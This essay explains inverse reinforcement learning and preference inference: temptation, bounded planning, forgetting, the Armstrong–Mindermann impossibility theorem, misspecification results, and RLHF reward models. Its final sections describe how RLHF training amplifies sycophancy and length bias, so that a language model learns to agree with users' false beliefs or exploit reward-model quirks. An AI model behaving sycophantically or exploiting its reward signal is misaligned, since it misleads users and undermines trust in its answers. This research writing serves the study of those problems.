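The result depends heavily on how much carelessness the observer allows for. If the donut lover's chance of wandering off were 0.01, the posterior in this example would rise to 0.76. Likewise, the program's answer rose above 0.59 when Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of high noise. A model without time inconsistency infers that the diner prefers donuts and treats the detour as noise, so its predictions about where the diner will eat next are vague. Still, 0.59 is close to even odds, and a recommender that relied on it would have about a four in ten chance of being wrong.

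### What onlookers made of the walks

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, they told 120 participants that the diner knew the area and showed them two earlier visits that suggested she preferred the café. The participants then rated four explanations of either Alice's or Beth's walk on a three-point scale. Giving in to temptation scored highest for Alice and avoiding it for Beth, ahead of explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk. This was a fairly easy test for the theory, because the participants already had evidence that the diner liked the café, and temptation was one of the explanations they were given.

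In the second experiment, participants saw only a single walk, with no earlier visits and no assurance that the diner knew which places were open, and wrote their own explanations. There were 31 answers for a version of Alice's walk and 40 for a version of Beth's in which a noodle shop was closed. Temptation was no longer the most common explanation. People more often suggested that the diner hadn't heard of the nearer donut shop, preferred the further one, or was heading for the noodle shop without knowing it had closed. The program also ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation, and it agreed with the participants about the three most plausible explanations for each walk. It ranked temptation lower because, as the sums for Alice's walk suggest, a tempted diner takes such a route only if her values fall in a narrow range.

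In the third experiment, 50 people saw the diner who had chosen donuts twice in three visits, and 27 of them (54 per cent) thought the diner preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the program's 0.59 and report a 95 per cent interval of 7 points either way. With one answer from each of 50 people, that interval should be about 14 points either way, so the result is compatible with an even split. The two figures also measure different things, since 50 people who were each 59 per cent sure of the café might all have answered "café". The experiment does show that many people don't just count visits, because anyone who did would have answered "donuts".

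As with the food trucks, agreement with onlookers doesn't show what the diner preferred. Evans and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that finding a better standard is one of two priorities for further work.

### Was the donut a mistake?

As with loss aversion, choices alone can't show whether giving in was a mistake. The program counts it as one because it treats the undiscounted values as the diner's preferences and the discounting as a bias. That is reasonable for a smoker who wants to quit, but less obviously so for someone who likes to live for the moment. Evans, interviewed by Davey (2018) in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, gives the example of a person who has promised to clean the house and then can't resist a last-minute party. He says that one result of the research, in a sense, was realising how difficult the problem is.

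Hyperbolic choices may also not reflect temptation at all. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) studied choices between delayed payments. The hyperbolic pattern was stronger in people who chose inconsistently or felt unsure of their answers, and it grew when the researchers made the problems more complex. It appeared almost unchanged in problems that needed similar calculations but involved no delay. For money, at least, much of the pattern may come from difficulty with the calculations. An assistant would need to distinguish this difficulty from temptation, because it could help with the first by doing the calculations but might help with the second by keeping the donut shop out of sight.

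Even an observer who knew exactly how a person discounts might not be able to recover what they would want without discounting. Suppose two diners both discount hyperbolically with k = 1. The first gets 10 from a donut and then, one step later, 4 worth of regret in the everyday sense. The second gets 8 and no regret. When they choose, the donut is worth 8 to both of them, because the first diner's regret counts for only half. If a salad is worth 7 to each, they will choose donuts equally often. Without discounting, the first diner's donut is worth only 6, so she would be better off with the salad, while the second diner would still be better off with the donut.

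In this case, the observer could tell them apart by asking them to order three steps ahead, when the first diner would narrowly favour the salad. But Skalse and Abate prove that some such ambiguity remains in almost any environment in which every episode eventually ends. Whatever the person's true reward function, another one produces exactly the same behaviour but makes a different course of action best under exponential discounting, unless the two kinds of discounting apply the same discount to the first step of delay. More observations don't help, so the observer has to restrict the possible reward functions, for instance by assuming that only meals matter and that every step of the walk reduces the reward by the same amount. A broader proof extends the problem from discounting to biases of any kind.

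### Planners who stop early

People also make mistakes because they start acting before they have thought a plan through. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann et al., 2020) studies players in a maze where each key opens one door and then disappears. A player who wants a blue gem behind two doors may use her only key on the first door and get stuck, because she didn't look far enough ahead to see that she needed two keys. A softmax observer would take her failure as evidence that she didn't much want the gem.

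The 2020 model gives each simulated player a random search budget, which limits how many future situations she examines before moving. She heads for the most promising situation she has found, and plans again when she reaches the end of her plan or something unexpected happens. The observer keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that match what the player does. It extends a plan only when the player reaches the end of it, so it doesn't have to work out the best route to every goal in advance.

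Eight people judged the players' goals on ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. The model's inferences correlated at 0.89 with their average judgements, compared with 0.51 for a method based on softmax choice. On one path, the player turned back for a second key, and people quickly changed their minds about which gem she wanted. The softmax method didn't quickly revise its inference, because it treats undoing an earlier move as a fairly likely slip.

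Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the model on paths produced by five human players whose goals were known. Three quarters of the way along a path, the model ranked the right goal first 79 per cent of the time in the maze, where the goal was one of three gems, and 73 per cent of the time in a game of spelling words with blocks, which had five possible goals. These results are promising, although five players is a small sample and people outside such games rarely have so few possible goals.

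### Planners who forget

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people who forget what they have seen. The simulated user looks into a room, sees an object such as a ball, and must then walk to the end of a corridor marked with the same object. At every step, each memory of the object disappears with probability θ. When θ is 0, one look is enough. When θ is 0.4, the memory from a single look has a 22 per cent chance of lasting three steps, and the user learns to look several times before leaving. At 0.7, she forgets on the way and goes back to check. At 1, she guesses without looking.

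Zhu and colleagues infer both θ and the user's current memories from her movements. An observer who assumed perfect memory might instead conclude that the user keeps going back to the room because she likes it. For a user with a θ of 0.4, the posterior was at first split between 0.4 and 0.6, which produce similar behaviour, and then converged on 0.4. Across all the memory levels they tried, the average error fell by 90 per cent within 45 steps and ended at 0.0087.

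They then trained an assistant that could do nothing, remind the user of what she had seen, or tell her where to go. Reminders carried a small penalty and directions a larger one. The assistant mostly did nothing for users with good memories, reminded moderately forgetful ones, and gave directions to those who would have immediately forgotten a reminder. However, it knew what the users wanted and inferred only their limitations. The users were also simulated with the same kind of memory model the observer used, so the tests provide little evidence about what happens when that model is wrong.

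### People who are still finding out what they like

All these models assume the person already knows how much they value each outcome. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. One of its examples is a viewer who tries several film genres before discovering she likes thrillers best. A recommender system has data on what she watches, but not on how much she enjoys it, and has to infer her tastes while she is still working them out.

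The first case is a viewer who is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero as she gains experience. The recommender can do nearly as well as she does by suggesting whatever she watched last. If her total regret after T films is at most f(T), the recommender's is at most 1 + f(T), on a scale where the best film is worth 1 and the worst 0.

But the recommender can't in general recover the rest of her ranking. If a viewer watches only thrillers, her choices are free of regret whether thrillers are worth 1 to her and everything else 0, or she likes all genres equally. Any estimate of her tastes must be badly wrong in at least one of these cases, and since she keeps watching only thrillers in both, no later evidence can correct it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore prove that for some learners the recommender's total error grows in proportion to time,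 whatever method it uses. This becomes a practical problem when there are no thrillers left to watch.

The viewer's tastes are easier to infer if she keeps making softmax errors while her estimates of her own tastes improve. Suppose that, with β at 1, she ends up watching thrillers 70 per cent of the time, comedies 20 per cent and horror films 10 per cent. Taking natural logarithms of those shares gives an estimate that she values thrillers 1.25 units more than comedies, and comedies 0.69 units more than horror. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this kind of estimate converges on her true tastes if she learns fast enough and keeps sampling every genre, though the guarantee is weaker for genres she rarely watches.

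Her mistakes make this possible because they show how she ranks the options she doesn't usually choose. The recommender must still know β. The researchers also concede that softmax choice is an odd model of a limited mind, since a person would have to estimate every value perfectly to make errors in exactly the right proportions.

### An unfinished list

There could be many biases besides temptation, hasty planning and forgetting. *What are biases anyway*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the word "bias" covers such different kinds of thing that no toy model of it is universal. The models described here support this, since discounting changes the values a person acts on, forgetting changes their beliefs, and a search budget changes how many options they consider. Temptation itself has rival models. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System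 2* (2018) represents it as an interplay between a fast, automatic system and a slow, deliberate one, without a hyperbolic curve.

The modellers reply that a list can be useful before it is complete. In slides for a talk on their paper, Evans and colleagues propose building flexible models that cover a range of biases, then inferring from behaviour which of them, if any, a person has. The same method can handle new items. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, using walkers who didn't realise that they could cut through certain buildings. One walker reached her favourite destination in only one of three mazes. A program that inferred both her tastes and her understanding of the maze identified the favourite correctly, but one that inferred only her tastes picked the wrong destination with high confidence.

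Another reply is to learn the bias from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) explores this with the example of a graduate student who loses sleep to meet a deadline and then misses it. With a noisy-rationality model, we can't tell whether the student underestimated the work, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Data on how people usually misjudge such tasks could settle this, but only if we know what those people were aiming for.

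Small errors in the human model may do little harm. The maze model of 2020 was usually still right when the simulated players' search habits differed from those it assumed, although its accuracy fell from 73 to 53 per cent when they gave up searching much sooner. A missing explanation is more dangerous, because the program can attribute the behaviour to a bias it does include. If Alice went into the donut shop because she saw a friend through the window, a program that models temptation but not the wish to see friends will infer that she is weak-willed and prefers the café.

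This matters mainly because the plan on the slides ends with helping people overcome their biases, not just predicting what they do. An assistant that steers Alice round the donut shop helps her if she is prone to temptation, but otherwise it keeps her from seeing her friend. Leaving biases out of the model is no safer, because assuming that people are rational can also lead to interventions that leave them worse off, according to the 2018 paper on fast and slow systems. When both explanations fit, the assistant would do better to ask Alice why she went in than to observe more of her lunch choices.

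## The proof that behaviour alone cannot separate values from biases

The programs that recognised temptation and forgetfulness worked because researchers had decided beforehand what those weaknesses look like. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that, without further assumptions, no amount of behavioural data is enough to infer both what a person wants and how she goes wrong. This holds even for an observer who can already predict everything she will do.

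They divide a person into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The planner contains all her good sense and all her biases, and turns her wants into behaviour. Formally, a planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, a full list of what she does in every situation:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer sees π and has to recover both p and R, but different pairs of p and R can produce the same π, just as different pairs of numbers can add up to ten.

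### Nora's lunches

Suppose Nora eats in an office canteen, and her whole policy covers three situations. She picks salad over chips when she orders tomorrow's lunch online, chips over salad when she queues hungry at the counter, and water over cola at the drinks machine. The last four columns of the table each pair a planner with a reward function, and all four pairs produce exactly these choices. Each cell in those columns gives the value of the option she takes, then the value of the one she leaves.

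| Situation | Takes | Leaves | Perfect planner | Perverse planner | Planner that ignores reward | Planner that slips when hungry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a day ahead | Salad | Chips | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Queuing while hungry | Chips | Salad | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| At the drinks machine | Water | Cola | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The perfect planner always takes the option with the highest value, so it fits Nora's behaviour if the reward function rewards exactly what she does. The perverse planner always takes the option with the lowest value, so it fits the opposite reward function, in which everything she picks is bad for her. The third planner ignores reward and produces her habits whatever she wants, so it fits even if she wants nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann call these three pairs of planner and reward function degenerate. Most people would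 favour the last column, in which Nora prefers salad but gives in to chips when she is hungry.

The choice of column affects what an assistant buys Nora for lunch. If it assumes the perfect planner, it copies her choices, including the chips in the queue. If it assumes the perverse planner, it does the opposite of what she does and brings her cola. If it assumes that her planner ignores reward and that she wants nothing, it has no reason to prefer one lunch over another. It brings salad every time only if it uses the last column.

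Watching Nora for longer doesn't help. If she turns out to take the stairs rather than the lift, every column gains a row and still fits. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, where the observer can assume that a person chooses optimally, watching her in many different environments can clear up much of the ambiguity, but this doesn't work when the planner is also unknown.

The proof of the first theorem also uses the planner that ignores reward. Because this planner makes the same choices whatever the reward function is, every reward function is compatible with every behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without an extra premise.

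Allowing for noise in people's choices does not solve the problem. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), a standard noisy-rational model can fit any behaviour in which every action has some chance of being chosen, but the reward function that produces the fit need not be the person's own. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the model describes the person correctly.

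### How much an assistant could lose

Suppose values run from −1 to 1 and the assistant has one lunch to buy. If it buys salad, and Nora values chips at 1 and salad at −1, the regret is 2, the largest possible. Tossing a coin reduces the worst-case expected regret to 1, and no other strategy does better.

This is an instance of a theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann take from Everitt and colleagues (2017). Whatever policy π the assistant follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible in that environment:

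$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

To see why, consider the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, together with its negative. Any gain for the assistant under one is an equal loss under the other, so its two regrets add up to the whole gap, and at least one of them must be half the gap or more. Nora's behaviour is compatible with every reward function, so it can't rule out either of these two.

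Armstrong and Mindermann describe the potential regret as "near-maximal" in their introduction, but the bound they give is half the maximum. This is also a worst case. Observation alone can't rule out a loss of that size, but that doesn't mean a real assistant is likely to incur one.

### Why simpler explanations don't help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that a preference for simpler explanations does not rule out the perverse reading of Nora, however absurd or contrived it seems. Scientists usually rely on that preference to choose among theories that fit the data, and in machine learning it overcomes most impossibility results of this kind.

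They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Any program that outputs a fitting pair can be made to output Nora's policy by adding one instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a programmer can build the degenerate pairs from the policy with a few more instructions, such as "score 1 for whatever the policy does, then take the highest score". If the policy needs a million bits and the added instructions take 100 bits in each case, every fitting pair needs at least 999,900 bits, and the degenerate ones need at most 1,000,100.

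The sensible pair probably needs a longer description, because it has to specify how far hunger weakens Nora's resolve and the size of every other bias in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an anchoring experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A model of a real person would need many such details. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so twenty extra bits make it about a million times less likely.

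The sensible pair also has a mirror image, in which Nora loves chips and cola and plans badly except when she's hungry. A programmer needs only two minus signs to turn one into the other, so the two are similarly complex.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue in an appendix that degenerate pairs need not be slow to run. To choose between two lunches, the perfect planner would have to score each one by running Nora's whole policy, but a slightly longer planner can recognise this kind of reward function and run the policy only once. Others suggested that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. That rules out the three pairs in the table, but not a pair that uses one degenerate explanation in some situations and another in the rest.

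### What the proof covers

Two of the results, that every reward function fits the behaviour and that the regret can reach at least half its maximum, need no assumption about simplicity. The results about simplicity hold only in a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express basic operations, such as flipping a sign or finding the largest value, in at most c bits. In such a language, the degenerate pairs are at most c bits more complex than the simplest pair that fits, and any pair differs in complexity from its mirror image by at most c bits. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character, and no agreed definition of "reasonable" excludes that language.

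Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, but they label this remaining step a conjecture. Their reasons are that biases take detail to describe and that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple rule for inferring values from behaviour. A proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", and they note that such a definition would probably solve the original problem.

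The conjecture matters because a difference of c bits can greatly change a probability. If c is 100, the proved part still allows the sensible pair to be 100 bits shorter than its degenerate rivals, and the prior would then favour it overwhelmingly. If two minus signs add twenty bits, the mirror image is a million times less likely. So simplicity might do more against the perverse reading than the theorem suggests. But few people would want an assistant's view of their values to depend on how many bits its programming language uses for a minus sign.

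### Assuming when people choose well

People constantly judge what others want and when they lapse, and their judgements often agree, even though the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about what humans are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these beliefs can't have been learned from behaviour alone. They call such beliefs normative assumptions. "Nora chooses better when she isn't hungry" is one, and it immediately singles out the last column of the table. The softmax rule is another, and so is the diner model's assumption that undiscounted values are what Alice wanted.

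But the observed choices can't show whether the assumption is correct. Someone who thinks that Nora orders salad for show and is honest only when hungry will conclude from the same table that she prefers chips. People also agree on such assumptions only up to a point, so the preferences that engineers infer will depend on whose assumptions they build in. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a 1974 study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a choice problem and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

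The same difficulty affects attempts to detect manipulation. Suppose an app shows Nora advertisements until she buys cola every day. If an observer assumes she is still rational, her reward function must have changed, and her purchases involve no regret. If the observer assumes her reward function is unchanged, they involve high regret. Both readings fit her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann adopt the second, and propose that a machine overrides a person's preferences when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour leads to high regret. This definition also lacks a natural baseline, because it counts a machine that merely fails to make Nora perfectly rational as overriding her preferences.

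### Asking people, and looking inside

If we ask Nora what she wants, her answer is formally another action in another situation, so it adds a row to the table. Most people would take it as good evidence if she said she wished she hadn't eaten the chips, but the perverse planner fits that row too, since it can have her say the opposite of what she means. To learn from her words, an observer must assume that she is usually sincere and knows what she wants.

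That assumption is much milder than perfect rationality, and few people would reject it, but it isn't entirely safe. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people overlook their own biases, and that trivial changes such as the order of the questions alter how people assess their own values. Felt regret is similarly unreliable. Nora may regret the chips only because she has just read an article about dieting. Her pulse is harder to fake than her words, but if it quickens when the chips arrive, someone still has to decide whether that means delight or guilt.

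Evidence from inside the mind might separate values from biases better than behaviour does. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who holds a full house. Only four tens can beat her, and the cards make it very unlikely that her opponent has them, but he has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

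If she were a program, one could read the code to find out what she wants. A money-seeker would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half, while a flatterer would estimate it from her opponent's manner and call if it was below a half. But this works only if variables with names like "chance of winning" mean what they seem to mean, and nothing in a brain is labelled that way. One could also watch her play when she knows her opponent's hand, but one would still have to assume that she chooses sensibly in those games.

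### A forgiving standard of rationality

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest replacing the preference for simplicity with resource rationality, the theory that people make good use of limited time and brainpower. The observer would start with a prior over how long people think and how much detail they keep in mind. This standard allows for mistakes and gives more weight to decisions that people thought about for longer. Preferences then correspond to what someone would do if she were more thoughtful, reflective and informed. If Nora thinks longer about her advance orders than about what she grabs in the queue, the observer should conclude that she prefers salad.

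The perverse planner does badly by this standard. Finding the worst option takes as much effort as finding the best, and it is hard to see why a limited mind would spend its effort that way. But the perfect planner meets the standard easily, because it assumes that Nora makes no mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, and we place no limits on her utility function, we can't tell whether she likes apples or wanted to buy exactly that sequence of fruit. The standard therefore needs limits on what people can plausibly want as well as on how they think.

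Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim only that their approach "may avoid" the problem and offer no proof. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered the idea and thought it extremely difficult in practice. One version would explain biases as good solutions to the problems humans faced as they evolved, but that assumes people aim roughly to maximise their reproductive fitness, which they plainly don't.

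### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accepted the theorem and tried to find out how little an observer needs to assume. Both of their methods assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. That still permits the perverse reading, so each method adds a second assumption. One assumes that the observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks, and so can learn her biases there and use them to infer what she wants in others. The other assumes that her planning is close to optimal.

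They tested the methods on simulated agents in 14-by-14 gridworlds where seven squares carried a reward or penalty. Agents sometimes slipped sideways when they moved. One agent planned optimally. The others were a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted agent, and two that were overconfident or underconfident about where a move would take them. Each also had a noisy version that chose actions by the softmax rule, making twelve agents in all.

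A neural network served as the planner. When rewards were known for 7,000 examples, the network trained on those and was then used to infer the rewards in another 1,000. When no rewards were known, the network first learned to imitate optimal agents in simulation. Training then adjusted the network and the reward estimates together to fit 8,000 examples of the agent's behaviour. The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards.

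| Agent | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes noisy | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known | Exact planner, assumes optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Noisy | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy and naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |

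Learning the bias scored an average of 9.8 points higher than assuming noise when some rewards were known, and 6.7 points higher when none were. But a network plans only approximately, which lowered the scores. Replacing it with an exact planner raised the score for the optimal agent to 98.1, about ten points above either learning method. The exact planner also did better on the naive agent, even though it was an incorrect model of how that agent plans.

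Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning. Their results support this for agents without noise. Human behaviour is always noisy, however, and for the noisy agent the exact planner scored 8.7 while both learning methods scored about 91. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have done well on both kinds of agent, but they didn't include one in the comparison.

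Another of their tests illustrates the theorem. When they skipped the initial training on optimal agents and fitted the planner and the rewards together from scratch, the network correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal agent's moves in new gridworlds, compared with 63.6 per cent after the initial training. Yet the rewards it inferred were worth just 2.6 per cent of the maximum.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) returns to the idea of learning biases from tasks with known rewards. Sport provides some of these tasks. One example in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a player serving in a match, whose reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Knowing the reward makes it easier to infer from her choices what she believes about her chances. But people may well have different biases in different kinds of task, so it is difficult to apply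 what is learned from sport to other choices, such as what to have for lunch.

### Which errors an observer can afford

Every model of human behaviour is wrong somewhere, so it helps to know which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for an observer with unlimited data, using two criteria. The stricter one requires the inferred reward function to rank all policies in the right order, while the looser one only requires it to identify the best.

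A wrong β passes the stricter test because it rescales all the inferred values without changing their order. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also bounds how far a demonstrator with an unexpected β falls short of the behaviour the learner assumes. The bound grows with the square of the relative error, so it is 25 times as large for an error of 50 per cent as for one of 10 per cent.

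The softmax model allows no other departure under the strict criterion, but under the looser one the person may choose by any rule that gives every action some chance and makes the best action the most likely in each situation. Someone who is merely careless or moody would satisfy this. The café customer who preferred coffee but usually got tea by default would not, and neither would Nora in the queue, if she prefers salad. Assuming perfectly optimal choice allows no departures at all.

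Errors about discounting or the effects of actions are worse, because with either one, none of the standard models is guaranteed to identify even the best policy. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount rate doesn't guarantee a nearly correct answer, as they had expected it would in 2022. They used a scale on which two reward functions are 0 apart if they rank all policies alike and 1 apart if their rankings are opposite. However small the error in the discount rate, the observer can't be sure of inferring a reward function within 0.5 of the true one.

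A small error about how someone discounts the future can reverse her inferred preferences. Suppose a customer prefers tea to coffee by one unit, and each step of delay multiplies value by 0.9 for her. An observer who assumes 0.91 might infer that tea also brings her an immediate loss of 910 units and a gain of 1,000 one step later. At 0.91 these cancel out, so the inferred function fits her orders perfectly. At her real rate they add up to −10, so the function rates coffee nine units above tea.

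Nobody would seriously propose such a reward function for tea, so one possible remedy is to restrict which reward functions are considered. Skalse and Abate agree that this might remove these cases, but the observer must then be sure that the true function is among those that remain. The economics literature handles the same ambiguity with its own assumptions, for example that people's expectations are correct. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also cites a 2021 result that some predictions about behaviour in new circumstances are the same for every reward function that fits the observed behaviour, so an observer who needs only those predictions does not have to resolve the ambiguity.

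A third theorem shows that, for softmax and every other model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can lead to an almost entirely wrong ranking. But this way of measuring error ignores the size of a preference. With β at 1, someone who prefers tea by a hundredth of a unit of reward orders it 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone who prefers coffee by the same amount orders tea 49.75 per cent of the time. An observer could easily confuse the two and get the ranking backwards, but each wrong drink would be only a hundredth of a unit worse.

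These theorems concern what an observer can guarantee, and typical errors may be smaller. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of human behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced them.

Some biases may call for an experiment rather than more observation. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies confirmation bias in a simulated user who learns by trial and error but plays down bad results that contradict her expectations. She has some chance of staying with the worse of two options forever, and an observer who only watches may mistake this for a preference. The paper proposes a series of trials in which the observer withholds all rewards. The observer can then identify her true preference, provided the bias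 has the assumed form. However, the observer must be able to control her rewards, and she must go without them for a while.

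## Language models trained on people's comparisons

Much of a chatbot's manner comes from training on the choices of people who compare two answers and pick the better one. As with Nora's lunches, developers have to assume something about the people who made these choices before they can infer what those people want.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict text, then to imitate examples of good answers. Paid raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any answer. Further training makes the language model more likely to write answers that score well.

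### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, a rater prefers A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives 73 per cent.

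This is the softmax choice rule for two options. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the term for option A gives the same expression, with β × U in place of r. The 73 per cent is the tea lover's chance of ordering tea. Developers usually set β to 1 for every rater and every question, so they treat all disagreement as random slips.

They fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. As Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, write it, training minimises

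$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the rater preferred, y_l is the other answer, and 𝔼 is the average over all the comparisons. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers about getting red wine out of a carpet, and 62 prefer the first. The best fit scores the first answer ln(62/38), or about 0.49, higher than the second. Adding ten points to both scores would fit just as well, so we can't tell from the comparisons whether both answers are good or both would ruin the carpet.

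Real datasets rarely contain 100 judgements of the same pair, so the reward model has to generalise from many different pairs. It learns whatever features the preferred answers share, which may include accuracy, but also length, layout or a flattering tone.

### Half a point for length

Suppose two answers are equally good, but length alone adds 0.5 to the longer one's score in raters' minds, perhaps because it looks more thorough. The longer answer wins 62 per cent of comparisons, since σ(0.5) is 0.62. A reward model that fits these judgements correctly will add the same 0.5 to the longer answer's score.

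The next stage of training exploits that half point. Developers maximise the score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because a model trained on the score alone may stop writing grammatical sentences. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal solution, which in slightly different notation is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

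where π₀ is the probability that the starting model writes answer y, and τ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the starting model writes the long answer half the time. With τ at 1, the trained model writes it 62 per cent of the time, in line with the raters. With τ at 0.1, the half-point lead multiplies the odds by e⁵, or 148, and the trained model writes the long answer 99 per cent of the time.

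This can happen even when the long answer is worse. If the short answer is better by 0.4, the long one still leads by 0.1, and raters choose it about 52 per cent of the time. With τ at 0.1, the trained model writes the long answer 73 per cent of the time, with a regret of 0.4 each time.

Developers can also use a reward model without retraining the language model. The language model drafts several answers, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If the reward model scores long answers above equally good short ones, and four drafts of equal quality are each as likely to be long as short, the user gets a long one 94 per cent of the time.

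A developer who knew about the half point for length could include it in the human model. The formula would add 0.5 when predicting what raters choose, and the fitted score would then measure quality alone. But some raters may choose long answers because they want the detail, and the developer can't tell from the comparisons which raters those are.

Shapira and colleagues study the same mechanism for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false. They prove that training makes agreement more common exactly when, among the starting model's answers, those that agree have a higher average e^(r/τ) than those that don't. The change is small if the starting model almost always or almost never agrees, because its answers then vary little in whether they agree.

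That average gives great weight to rare, very high scores. Suppose half of a model's answers correct the user, and each scores 1. The other half agree with the user. Of these, 95 per cent score 0, but 5 per cent are so charming that they score 4. Agreeing answers average only 0.2, and light training (τ = 4) reduces their share from 50 to 46 per cent. Heavier training (τ = 1) raises it to 58 per cent. A developer who tested only the lightly trained version would think training was making the model less likely to agree with users.

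Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this predicted which way the language model's behaviour would shift. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. This does not remove the sycophancy already in the starting model, and someone still has to determine which of the users' beliefs are false.

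### Answers with no opinion behind them

Length distorted how raters expressed their preferences, but *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many judgements may not express a preference at all. It draws on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political questions months apart gave only weakly related answers to some of them. He concluded that many had no opinion to report. Researchers call answers with no opinion behind them non-attitudes, and people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

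Other answers express preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever comes to mind. This helps explain why people sometimes choose A over B but rate B higher. Raters may also interpret the question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, they can disagree about which response is more helpful even when they agree about what each response offers.

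People without an opinion would do little harm if they guessed at random. Suppose 70 per cent of raters have a view on the two carpet answers, and 60 per cent of those prefer the short one. If the rest choose at random, the short answer still wins 57 per cent of comparisons. If the rest pick the long answer because it looks as if more work went into it, the short one wins only 42 per cent, and the reward model wrongly ranks the long answer higher.

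Ghafouri and colleagues propose finding such judgements by testing raters for consistency. A developer can repeat a question later, reword it, swap the order of the answers, or ask several questions about the same value. None of these checks will detect a rater who always reads "helpful" as "comforting". To detect that, the developer has to interview raters or compare how different groups interpret the question.

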